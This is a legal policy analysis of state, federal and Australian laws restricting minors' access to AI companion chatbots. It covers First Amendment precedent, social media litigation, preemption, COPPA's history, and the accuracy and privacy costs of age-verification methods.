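States seldom win under strict scrutiny, but *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968) makes it easier for them to restrict minors' access to sexual material. The case involved a luncheonette owner who had sold magazines with nude pictures to a 16-year-old. Adults had a right to buy the magazines, but the Court held that a state could define obscenity more broadly for minors. New York needed only a rational reason for its law and did not have to prove that the magazines harmed anyone.

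California asked the Court to treat violent video games the same way in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The Court refused and applied strict scrutiny. The state admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to minors. Its studies mostly found correlations, and the effects they reported were small and similar to those of violent cartoons, which the state did not restrict. The Court added that states have no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". A federal judge has since used that line in a ruling that permanently blocked Louisiana's age checks for social media, according to Biometric Update's *NetChoice wins permanent injunction to Louisiana social media age check law*.

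*Brown* is a serious obstacle to chatbot laws, since most of the data on minors come from surveys that cannot separate cause from effect. Justice Samuel Alito's separate opinion, which Chief Justice John Roberts joined, is somewhat more favorable to states. Alito agreed that California's law was unconstitutional, but because it was too vague. He thought the majority had been too quick to assume that new interactive technology affects children no differently from books.

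Parental controls also make state restrictions harder to defend, because a judge may see the controls as a less restrictive alternative. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Court favored letting households ask their cable company to block sexual channels, rather than restricting the channels' hours. Fewer than 0.5% of subscribers had asked, but the Court would not presume that fully informed parents would fail to act. Yet in the Annenberg V-chip experiment, only 10% of the families trained to use the chip were using it after a year. Judges still rely on the availability of controls. SCOTUSblog reported that the trial judge who blocked Mississippi's parental consent law noted that parents already had "many tools at their disposal".

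In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court made age checks for sexual material easier to defend. Texas required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law by six votes to three. It reasoned that minors had no right to the material, so Texas could require proof of age, and that the burden on adults was incidental. A state can rely on this case to keep minors out of sexual role-play with a chatbot. The case gives much less support to an age check for all companions, because minors have a right to conversations about grief, football or homework.

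### Social media laws in court

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over California's or New York's chatbot laws. The best evidence of how these laws might fare in court comes from challenges to social media laws, many of them brought by NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, Reddit and Snap.

| State | What the law requires | Latest ruling | Result for the state |
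|---|---|---|---|
| California | Platforms must estimate children's ages | Ninth Circuit, March 2026 | Won on this point for now |
| Ohio | Parental consent under 16 | Sixth Circuit, June 2026 | Won |
| Texas | Parental permission for minors to download most apps | Supreme Court, July 2026 | Can enforce during the lawsuits |
| Texas | Online services must monitor and filter what minors see | Fifth Circuit, July 2026 | Lost |
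| Virginia | One hour a day under 16 unless a parent consents | Fourth Circuit, August 2026 | Cannot enforce for now |
| Florida | No accounts under 14, and parental consent at 14 and 15 | Eleventh Circuit, October 2026 | Can enforce during the lawsuit |
| Georgia | Age checks, and parental consent under 16 | Eleventh Circuit, October 2026 | Won |

The circuits are regional federal appeals courts. Trial judges must follow the circuit above them but not the others. Of the circuit rulings in the table, only the Ninth Circuit's binds trial judges in California, and none binds those in New York, which is in the Second Circuit.

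Florida's case is the most encouraging for states that want to restrict AI companions. The law applies only to platforms that children use heavily and that combine algorithms with at least one of several addictive features. The court decided that a law written this way is probably content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny (White, 2026, *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law*). It thought the law would probably survive because protecting minors from social media addiction is an important aim and the law "doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary".

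The Sixth Circuit went further in Ohio's case. According to internetcases, the court found that the law depends on content and applied strict scrutiny, but still upheld it. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio’s Social Media Limits for Minors* (2026) noted that the panel was divided. Mike Masnick of Techdirt criticized the ruling, writing that the opinion opened with "cherry-picked" horror stories and ignored evidence that the picture is more complicated. If he is right, the court required much less proof from Ohio than the Supreme Court required from California in *Brown*. MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) reported in October that NetChoice was preparing to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

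The Sixth Circuit also held that NetChoice could not argue on behalf of young users, because its members profit from keeping minors engaged and the minors may be better off using the platforms less. The same reasoning would apply to companion chatbots, so teenagers or their parents would have to bring that claim themselves, and they may also struggle. In the Texas filtering case, the Fifth Circuit ruled that a student organization lacked standing (the right to bring the suit), according to Mealey's *Split 5th Circuit Affirms One Injunction, Vacates Another* (2026).

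Georgia and California won mainly because NetChoice tried to block whole provisions before anyone had enforced them. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a challenger who does this must survey everything a law covers and show that a substantial share of it is unconstitutional. In Georgia, NetChoice had not even listed all the members the law applied to, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit likewise limited its decision on age estimation to "the record before us" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed*, 2026). Either state could still lose to a better-prepared challenge.

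*Moody* could help New York in particular. The state's newest law covers nearly every chatbot on the market, so a company challenging the whole law would have to address uses ranging from algebra help to simulated romance. Critics can easily call such a law too broad, but under *Moody* that breadth makes it harder for a court to strike down in full.

States have done worse in court when their laws target harmful content or limit time. In December 2025, a judge blocked Arkansas's ban on algorithms that could lead a user to suicide, drugs, an eating disorder or social media addiction (Law360, *NetChoice v. Griffin et al*). The Ninth Circuit mostly let California's 2024 law on addictive feeds stand in 2025, but objected to a default setting that hid "like" counts from minors because that rule singled out one kind of content.

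More court decisions are coming. *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Meta, TikTok and Google sued in November over California's ban on addictive social media features for under-16s, which takes effect in January. NetChoice sued New York the same month over mental health warnings on social media. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) objects that the state is forcing websites to speak for it, and Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* notes that a judge had already blocked a similar Colorado law. A notice that a chatbot is not human should be easier to defend in court, because courts are more lenient when the government requires a business to state a plain, undisputed fact.

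### Whether chatbot output counts as speech

All of this assumes that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. The leading decision is a trial judge's May 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit brought by Sewell Setzer's mother. The company asked for the case to be dismissed, arguing that users have a right to receive its characters' words. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She wrote that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that they are.

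Conway left open whether chatbot output is speech, though news reports sometimes describe her decision as a ruling that it is not. Peart and colleagues describe the decision more accurately as a judge declining to rule that the output was protected. Conway also allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech, which the Sixth Circuit would not let NetChoice do for minors in Ohio. The parties settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

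The companies' best argument rests on the First Amendment right to receive information. A teenager who reads an explanation of the French Revolution gets the same benefit whoever or whatever wrote it. Companies also choose how to train and instruct a chatbot, and those choices may express their own views of what it should say. In *Moody*, the Court treated a platform's choices about what to include in a feed as expression when the platform was applying its own content standards.

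The argument against protection is that no person at the company chooses or even sees the words of a given reply. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt about whether a company is expressing anything when it leaves decisions about content to an AI system. The argument seems stronger for a companion that improvises the part of a jealous boyfriend than for one that recites a script its maker wrote. But it leaves the point about listeners unaddressed, and like many lawyers, I expect higher courts to give at least some protection to ordinary chatbot conversation.

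Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, provides a separate defense by protecting online services from liability for material that other people supply. The Fifth Circuit relied on it to block Texas's requirement that platforms monitor and filter content. The Eleventh Circuit held that it did not affect Georgia's limits on targeted advertising, because those govern what platforms themselves do. Peart and colleagues note that no court had decided by October 2025 whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content. Chatbot operators would find it awkward to use this defense alongside the First Amendment, because claiming a reply as the company's own speech makes it harder to argue that someone else supplied it.

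### A ban, a flattery rule and a time cap

Suppose a state bans companion chatbots for anyone under 18, prohibits chatbots from flattering minors, and limits minors to two hours of chatbot use a day unless a parent agrees. If a court decided that chatbot output is not speech, the state would need only a rational basis and would probably keep all three provisions, although a judge might still count what the teenager types as speech. The question is harder if the output is protected.

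The level of scrutiny for a ban on companions would depend on how the law defines them. A law that defines a companion by its friendly or romantic conversation is based on content, so it would face strict scrutiny. A law modeled on Florida's, which identifies products by their features and by how heavily children use them, might face only intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny the ban would probably fail, because the state would have to prove harm from ordinary use and explain why it could not instead prohibit sexual role-play or require a better response to signs of distress. The ban could also fail under intermediate scrutiny, because it goes well beyond Florida's, which stops at 14 and then lets parents decide, and because it would make adults prove their age to have conversations that minors also have a right to. A ban for children under 13 or 14 would have a better chance.

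The flattery rule has better evidence, since randomized experiments have found that flattering chatbots change people's behavior, though the participants were adults. But it is harder to defend legally, because an official can only tell whether "you handled that well" is flattery by reading the conversation and judging whether the child deserved the praise. The rule therefore depends on content, and arguably on viewpoint, since it restricts praise but not criticism.

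New York's law prohibits flattery, among other chatbot behaviors. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) reports that the law's drafters described these behaviors as "design features", which would help the state argue that it is regulating a product. A judge may not accept that label if finding the feature requires reading what the chatbot wrote. The law could also be vulnerable to a vagueness challenge, because the Constitution requires laws to give fair notice of what they forbid. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A rule that bars chatbots from making false claims to keep a child paying would be safer, since the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech.

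The time cap applies regardless of what the child and the chatbot discuss, so the state could reasonably ask for intermediate scrutiny. But the closest precedent is Virginia's limit of one hour a day on social media, which a federal judge blocked in February 2026 (DLA Piper, *Virginia’s Social Media Time‑Limit Law for Minors Blocked*, 2026). In August, a divided Fourth Circuit refused to let Virginia enforce the limit during the appeal (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits*, 2026). When the court heard the appeal in October, one judge thought the law had a "big brother atmosphere" (Law360, *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*).

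A state could argue that a two-hour cap is more generous than Virginia's one-hour limit, and that a chatbot is a single product, whereas Virginia restricted access to much of what people say to each other online. However, the cap would cut off chemistry help as well as simulated romance, and existing research gives no clear reason to choose two hours over one or four. The cap is more likely to be upheld than the flattery rule, but a state would be unwise to count on it before the Fourth Circuit decides.

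### What Congress might override

A valid federal law can override a state law even if the state law satisfies the First Amendment. This is called preemption. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states require more, or it can bar them from requiring more. Which state laws are displaced depends heavily on the exact wording of the federal law. The children's privacy law of 1998 displaces only state rules that are "inconsistent" with it, so states can still enforce similar ones. A clause that displaced every state law "related to" chatbots would override far more.

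The House passed the KIDS Act, a package of online safety measures, on June 29, 2026, by 267 votes to 117, under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The package would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that supporters call the package a minimum standard and that it contains no clause overriding state AI laws.

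A bipartisan group of 44 state attorneys general nevertheless warned that the bill could limit their power to enforce stronger protections. Their worry is reasonable even without a clause aimed at AI, because a company can argue in court that a stricter state rule conflicts with the federal one. The attorneys general bring most of the cases under the chatbot laws, so they know the problem from practice but also have an interest in keeping their authority.

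On August 5 a Senate committee approved four bills on children's online safety, some of which deal with chatbots and addictive design. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The main Senate bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, passed the committee unanimously, according to Hagen (2026), *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. It would give platforms a "duty of care", an obligation to design their products with children's safety in mind, which the House package left out. Another Senate committee had approved the GUARD Act, which would restrict AI companions for minors, in April. In June that bill was waiting for a vote of the full Senate, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026).

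General AI bills are probably the greater threat to the state chatbot laws. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal from June. The same month, the White House offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act and federal age verification in return for blocking state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). A September Senate draft would also have overridden state laws, while creating a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Whether any of these would affect Adam's Law, and how, would depend on whether the final text made an exception for child safety.

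### The president's order

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money, and called for a bill to override state laws. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law. The order excluded child safety laws from the proposed bill but did not clearly exempt them from the lawsuits.

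Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly passing AI laws anyway. California and New York enacted their newest chatbot laws after that report. The White House has also shown some sympathy for the states' aim. A framework it published in March endorsed parental controls and protections for minors against sexual and self-harm content.

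By early December 2026, none of the federal bills had become law. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. Smith (2026) thinks this change could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). New York's law takes effect on January 1, so operators have to prepare for it without knowing whether a court or Congress will later set it aside.

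## Age limits

Many websites and apps require users to be at least 13 because of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, or COPPA. The Act requires companies to get a parent's permission before they collect personal information from a child under 13. It does not bar those children from any service, but most large services decided it was easier to exclude them, at least officially. Lawmakers have mostly set the age threshold for companion chatbots at 18, but they still have to decide how hard a company must try to find out which users are younger than that.

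### How 13 became the line

Edward Markey, who sponsored the Act in the House, first wanted it to cover everyone under 16. Online retailers objected because they would have lost easy access to teenage customers. *How 13 Became the Internet's Age of Adulthood* (Jargon, 2019) recounts that civil liberties groups also objected, fearing that teenagers who needed a parent's permission might be unable to look up birth control or get help with abuse. Kathryn Montgomery ran the Center for Media Education, which had exposed television stations for listing cartoons as educational. She had pushed the FTC to investigate children's websites, but she agreed that the civil liberties groups' concerns were real.

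The lower age came from advertising practice. Lee Peeler, an FTC official who helped write the Act, told Jargon that "under 12" had been a common rule of thumb for marketing to children since the 1970s. According to *Why 13*, an article from the online safety nonprofit FOSI, policymakers and industry negotiated the final age without relying on research into adolescent development. Markey later said he had known 13 was too young, but "it was the best I could do."

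The age limit therefore owes much to an old judgment about when children understand commercials, so it is a poor guide to when a child can handle an attachment to a chatbot. Families nevertheless came to treat it as a safety rating. Harvard researchers who interviewed families over five years found that most did not know the age requirement was about privacy.

### Why companies preferred not to know

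The Act covers websites and apps aimed at children under 13, and other services only if they have actual knowledge that a particular user is under 13. Companies it covers must get "verifiable" consent from a parent, so a child cannot just tick a box on the parent's behalf. The parent might return a signed form, pay by credit card or speak to trained staff by telephone.

The Act had some success on services made for children. Companies such as Club Penguin and Webkinz either limited what children could do or set up ways to get consent. A year after Congress passed the Act, the Center for Media Education found that websites were collecting much less data about children.

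The Act gave services for general audiences a reason not to learn their users' ages. Suppose an 11-year-old enters her real date of birth on a social network. The company turns her away, because letting her in would mean finding a parent and getting permission. If she tries again and claims to be 25, she gets an adult's account, and the company can lawfully collect her data because it does not know her age. Looking for such accounts would only create legal duties for the company. Benton Institute's *Where 20 years of child online protection law went wrong* describes companies that maintained they were "not directed" at children and never asked users' ages, which lawyers said helped them avoid the Act.

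Television regulators could not separate young viewers from older ones watching the same broadcast. Online services could have separated their users by age, but the law gave them a reason not to.

### Parents who helped their children lie

*Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011) reports a July 2011 survey of 1,007 American parents with children aged 10 to 14. Facebook's minimum age was 13, but 55% of the 12-year-olds and 32% of the 11-year-olds had accounts (Stanford CIS, 2011).

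Most of these children had joined with their parents' knowledge. In *Why parents help children violate Facebook age rules*, her own summary on GovLoop, boyd reported that 36% of all the parents said their child had joined Facebook before turning 13, and about two-thirds of those parents had helped create the account. Only about half of the parents knew that Facebook had a minimum age, and a third of those thought it was just a recommendation.

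The survey shows that parents will help a child get around an age limit when they see no danger in the service and do not know the reason for the limit. Many wanted their children to keep in touch with relatives and classmates. These findings do not quite support the researchers' conclusion that lawmakers should avoid age-based privacy rules altogether. A parent who would help an 11-year-old share photographs with her grandmother might not help her get a simulated boyfriend. The same parent might well help her use ChatGPT for homework, so families are likely to resist a limit on a whole general assistant more than a limit on its companion features.

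Even a weak limit seems to have kept some children out. In a 2011 Pew survey that boyd and colleagues cite, 45% of 12-year-olds who were online used a social network, compared with 82% of 13-year-olds. Children that close in age would not normally differ so much. Some 12-year-olds were probably waiting until they turned 13, although they could have joined by entering a false birth year.

### The YouTube settlement

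YouTube's terms required account holders to be at least 13, and it told at least one advertising company that it had no younger viewers and did not need to comply with the Act. During the same period, it told toy companies such as Mattel how popular it was with children aged 6 to 11. The FTC and New York's attorney general used these sales pitches as evidence that YouTube knew about its young audience. In September 2019 Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million, then the largest penalty under the Act.

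Under the settlement, channel owners also had to say whether their videos were for children. In January 2020, YouTube stopped showing personalized advertisements with those videos and turned off their comments for all viewers, which let it protect children without checking anyone's age.

In *COPPAcalypse?*, the economists Garrett Johnson, Tesary Lin, James Cooper and Liang Zhong measured the effect. They compared children's channels with others among about 5,000 of the most popular US channels, before and after the change. The children's channels put out 13% less content than the comparison predicted, and their views fell by 22%. The channels' owners also shifted toward videos that did not count as children's.

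These figures show that the restrictions made children's videos less profitable and harder to find, but not whether children were worse off, since nobody assessed the quality of the videos that disappeared. Some parents would have welcomed fewer toy advertisements disguised as play. The shift away from the children's label is more worrying, because a child who watches an unlabeled video gets none of the label's protections. In 2025 Disney agreed to pay $10 million after the FTC alleged that it had failed to label some of its YouTube videos as made for children.

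### The amended rule of 2025

In January 2025 the FTC approved the first changes to its rule under the Act since 2013, and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of them. Companies now need separate permission before they disclose a child's data to others for purposes such as targeted advertising. The FTC said this includes disclosing the data for training AI. Companies also cannot keep children's data indefinitely. The rule now covers biometric data such as fingerprints and voiceprints, and it lets parents consent by text message in some cases.

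The FTC could not change the age of 13 or the actual knowledge standard, because Congress wrote both into the Act. The knowledge standard is hard to apply to chatbots. A child who watches videos may never reveal her age, but a child who talks to a chatbot every evening will probably mention her teacher or her tenth birthday. If an employee reads that message, the company has actual knowledge. It is less clear whether the company has actual knowledge if only its software has processed the message, and an operator that wanted to stay ignorant could avoid having employees read the messages.

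### What the chatbot laws require companies to find out

The table compares the main approaches. All of them define a minor as someone under 18.

| Law | What it restricts | What the operator must do about age |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (proposed federal law) | All use of AI companions by minors | Verify that every user of a companion is an adult |
| New York | Twelve features | Determine that a user is not a minor before providing them |
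| California | Time, memory, notifications and various behaviors | Determine each user's age, or protect everyone |
| Colorado | Various behaviors | Use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age |
| Georgia | Various behaviors | The same, but only in proportion to the risk of sexual content |
| Most other states with special rules for minors | Various behaviors | Act once it knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor |
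| Australia | Sexual content and other harmful material | Check ages before giving access to it |

**The GUARD Act.** A Senate committee unanimously approved this bill on April 30, 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026). The approved version, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would take effect 180 days after becoming law. On that day, companies would have to freeze every existing account on an AI companion until the user proved they were an adult. Companies could accept an identity document, or age information from a bank, device or app store that had checked one, but not just a typed date of birth. They would have to recheck users' ages periodically. Each violation could cost up to $250,000.

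Companies could not benefit from not knowing users' ages under the bill, since they would have to verify everyone. The bill deals less well with mixed audiences. The first draft would have required age checks for every chatbot, and the committee narrowed this to companions. But the new definition includes a chatbot that engages with a user's "emotional disclosures" in a way that simulates a sustained relationship. A general assistant could meet that definition with some users and not with others. Its operator would have to verify all users or stop the product from behaving like a companion, at least with unverified users.

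The GUARD Act would give parents no say, so a parent who thought a companion was helping a lonely 17-year-old could not lawfully let the teenager keep using it. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) objects to this and argues that companions can help minors as tutors, coaches or therapists. The objection is stronger for emotional support than for tutoring, because a tutor that sticks to algebra would probably fall outside the Act's definition of a companion.

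The text published by the New York State Senate uses the old language of actual knowledge, defining a "covered minor" as a user whom the operator actually knows to be a minor. But it also bars operators from providing the twelve features to a user unless they have used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. The law firm Fox Rothschild reads this as shifting the burden toward checking ages, which seems right, because an operator that does not check ages cannot lawfully offer the features to anyone.

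Until the state's regulations on age checks are in effect, operators can accept a user's claim to be a minor but not a claim to be an adult. This removes the advantage that the 1998 Act gave to an 11-year-old who claimed to be 25. A company can avoid age checks by removing the twelve features for all users, although news reports often describe the law as requiring age verification. Tech:NYC, a trade group, warned that the law could cut children off from "tools that help them learn", according to AFP's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026). The law does not forbid tutoring, but a company could decide that excluding minors is safer than building a version for them.

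**California.** Adam's Law explicitly gives operators two options. An operator can determine users' ages, first from a signal that a phone's operating system or app store sends under another California law. If that fails, it must use the method in the state's law on addictive social media feeds. Or it can treat everyone as a child. Every user then starts with a limit of two hours a day, which the operator can lift only for people it actually knows to be adults. Few companies that sell subscriptions will choose the second option, but the operator of a small educational chatbot might, because it would never have to ask anyone's age.

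The law repeats an incentive from 1998 to exclude children. Most of its duties, including the risk assessment, crisis protocol and audits, apply only to operators that allow children to use their chatbots. A company that excludes children has to do little more than determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. Some companies will therefore exclude teenagers to save money, as Facebook did with children under 13. Any teenager who gets in anyway will be using a chatbot that was not designed with minors in mind. The main difference from 1998 is that the company cannot rely on a date of birth that the user types into its own sign-up page.

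**Colorado, Georgia and other states.** Tobey and colleagues found that most of the state laws protect minors only when an operator knows or has reason to know a user's age. This standard is stricter on operators than one that requires actual knowledge. A company whose chatbot discusses eighth-grade homework with someone every night has reason to know, even if no employee reads the conversations. But a company that keeps few records would have less reason to know, so companies can still gain some advantage by knowing less about their users. Colorado and Georgia reduce that advantage by requiring operators to estimate ages. Georgia requires this only where it is proportionate to the risk that a chatbot will produce sexual content, so the operator of a platonic companion that fosters dependence might never have to do it.

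Australia's rules for companion chatbots took effect in March 2026 under industry codes. The eSafety Commissioner registered the codes and can enforce them with fines of up to A$49.5 million. If a chatbot can produce sexual material, or content that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, the operator must keep minors away from that material, using age checks where necessary. Minors can still use companions that do not produce it, so companies have a reason to remove the material instead of excluding minors. The rules do much less about emotional dependence, which can develop without any of the restricted material.

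### How companies check ages, and how often they are wrong

These methods are collectively called age assurance. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into four groups and rates how reliable each is.

| Method | How it works | Reliability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age verification | The user shows a document, or a bank or agency confirms the user's age | High | It can reveal identity and exclude people without documents |
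| Age estimation | Software guesses from a face or voice | Low to medium | It is least accurate for teenagers and young adults |
| Age inference | Software guesses from what the user does on the service | Low to medium | It needs a history of use and monitors everyone |
| Parental controls | A parent sets up the child's device | High if used | Many parents do not use them |

Face scans are quick and need no documents, but people look much the same just before and after they turn 18. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2024, even the best programs misjudged teenagers' ages by three to five years on average. No program placed more than 35% of 13-year-olds within a year of their true age. The software has probably improved since then.

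Companies' own figures look much better. Yoti, which sells age checks, reports that its software judges about 99% of users aged 13 to 17 to be under 25. A service can allow for errors by asking anyone who looks under 25 for more proof of age. This will catch nearly all minors, but it will also stop many people aged 18 to 24, who are some of the heaviest users of chatbots.

Age inference suits chatbots better than most websites because users reveal so much about themselves. Lueks and colleagues note that it can run continuously and so detect when a child takes over an account an adult opened. It works poorly on new accounts, though, and a teenager can keep opening new ones. The researchers found no clear data on its accuracy.

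Suppose a chatbot has 1 million users, of whom 200,000 are minors, and its age check is wrong 10% of the time for both minors and adults. The check misses 20,000 minors and wrongly restricts 80,000 adults. In the next column, only the proportion of minors changes. The last column again has 200,000 minors, but a stricter check misses 2% of minors and wrongly restricts 25% of adults.

| | 20% are minors | 10% are minors | 20% are minors, stricter check |
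|---|---|---|---|
| Minors missed | 20,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Adults wrongly restricted | 80,000 | 90,000 | 200,000 |
| Adults as a share of everyone restricted | 31% | 50% | 51% |

When most users are adults, even a fairly accurate age check restricts many of them, and catching more minors usually means restricting more adults. In practice, the errors would cluster around age 18, because a 17-year-old is much more likely to pass as an adult than an 11-year-old. This makes the 20,000 missed minors somewhat less alarming.

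The effect of mistaking an adult for a minor depends on the law. Under the GUARD Act, the 80,000 adults would lose access to the chatbot until they proved their age. In New York, they would get a chatbot that does not flatter them or act as a friend. Most could correct the error by showing a document, so an operator that starts by estimating age needs documents from only 8% of its users. Minors mistaken for adults get the adult product under both laws, and few will complain, so those errors are unlikely to be corrected.

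### After Character.AI shut minors out

Character.AI announced on October 29, 2025, that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It first limited these users to two hours of it a day, lowered the limit over the following weeks, and ended the chats on November 25. It replaced them with interactive stories, in which the user chooses what happens next. To find minors, it combined its own software with checks by an outside company.

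The company had said that fewer than 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users reported being under 18, or fewer than 2 million worldwide. But in a Pew survey that autumn, 9% of American teenagers said they used Character.AI, or nearly 2 million in the United States alone. The survey included occasional users, so the two figures measure slightly different things, but the most likely explanation for the gap is that many teenagers had registered as adults, as children had on Facebook.

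Evidence about what the teenagers did next is mostly anecdotal. TechCrunch quoted one who was angry about the ban but happy that it might end their addiction. This mixed reaction fits the earlier study of Reddit posts, in which some teenagers quit because the company's restrictions frustrated them.

Others may have found the loss much harder. Namvarpour and colleagues found that teenagers wrote about platform changes and outages as well as the companions themselves. Earlier research they review suggests that when a chatbot seems to share a history with the user, an outage or a new model can feel like a break in a relationship.

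Studies of adults suggest the same. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher, surveyed 58 users of a companion app called Soulmate when it closed in 2023. Some hardly minded, others mourned, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. Her sample was small, and people with strong feelings were probably more likely to answer. Even so, if some adults who had chosen a companion app mourned its closure, lawmakers should expect some teenagers to do so too.

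Namvarpour and colleagues cite proposals for a better ending, including advance notice, support during the change and a copy of past conversations. Character.AI gave four weeks' notice. The GUARD Act would freeze accounts on a single day without requiring companies to warn anyone. Minors who have told a chatbot things they have told nobody else should learn of the ban before they are locked out. The Act's sponsors could require companies to warn minors, reduce their access gradually and direct them to human help, which would cost companies little.

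### Australia's social media limit and the move to other services

On December 10, 2025, Australia began requiring large social media companies to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. The limit covers services such as Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, but not stand-alone chatbots. Parents cannot waive the limit, which makes it a useful comparison for the GUARD Act.

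The government announced in January 2026 that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many of them must have had several accounts, and some accounts were probably no longer in use. The removals show that companies can find many young users once a law takes away the incentive not to look, but not how many children stopped using social media. By March the regulator had reported that many children under 16 still had accounts.

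Some children also tried other services. Around the time the limit began, smaller apps such as Yope and Lemon8 climbed the download charts, and the regulator asked their owners to assess whether the law covered those apps. Downloads are weak evidence that children switched permanently, since many people try a new app and soon delete it.

Research on pornography laws gives a better measure of migration. David Lang and colleagues studied internet searches in American states that began requiring age checks. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for a large site that did not comply rose by 48%. Searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, rose by 24%. Most of these searches probably came from adults who did not want to show identification, so the figures do not measure how many minors were kept out.

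The same could happen with chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) warns that restrictions may push children toward foreign services or models run on their own computers, with few or no safeguards. The risk is lower with social media because a teenager's friends have to move too. A companion needs no other users, so a teenager can replace it in an evening.

The danger that teenagers will move to illegal companions depends on what a law leaves available. A ban leaves a lonely 16-year-old with an illegal companion or none. New York and California let a company continue to offer her a restricted version, which can still direct her to a crisis line. She may find it dull and leave anyway, as Tech Policy Press notes. But many teenagers use one assistant for both schoolwork and companionship, and they would have less reason to leave if it still helped with their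 homework.

### Privacy objections and replies

An age limit affects adults too, because a company has to check every user's age to find the minors. An identity document shows a name and often an address as well as an age. Someone asking a chatbot about an abusive husband or an illness may not want to show identification first.

In October 2025 Discord, a chat service popular with teenagers, disclosed that hackers had broken into a contractor's systems and may have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. These users had sent in the photographs to appeal decisions about their age, so they were in a similar position to the 80,000 wrongly restricted adults in the example.

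People tend to support age checks in general but are less comfortable with the methods used to carry them out. Lueks and colleagues cite a survey in which 71% of American adults wanted social media companies to verify ages, and another in which two-thirds were uncomfortable giving those companies an identity document. In Australia, only 38% of adults were comfortable with a face or voice scan, and 16% with software that tracked their activity to guess their age.

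Rules on what data companies collect and keep can answer part of this objection. New York requires operators to offer more than one way to check age, including one that needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Operators must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it. The GUARD Act is looser and would let companies keep the data for as long as reasonably necessary to "maintain compliance".

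Better technology can also help. In one system that Lueks and colleagues describe, a user proves their age once to a bank or government agency and stores a digital credential. The user's device can then send a chatbot cryptographic proof that its owner is over 18, without revealing a name or date of birth. Australians in one study were more comfortable with such credentials than with any other method. People still need documents or a bank account to get one, and teenagers can borrow an older person's phone.

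Some defenders of age checks also argue that the checks add little privacy risk because chatbot companies already hold their users' secrets. This is fair if the company learns only that a user is over 18, but wrong if it learns the user's name, because a leak could then connect a real person to very private conversations.

California's phone-based age signal protects privacy the most. The adult who sets up a device enters the user's age without having to show a document, and apps receive only an age range, such as 13 to 15. The law treats a developer whose app receives the signal as knowing the user's age range. But the system depends on parents entering the right age, and in 2011 about two-thirds of the parents whose children joined Facebook below its minimum age had helped them do it.

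## Duties on how the chatbot behaves

Once an operator knows that a user is a minor, behavior duties govern what its chatbot may say. New York, California and Connecticut have written these duties differently. The differences matter most when a chatbot breaks the rules only occasionally, as any chatbot built on a language model probably will.

### Capability, features and reasonable measures

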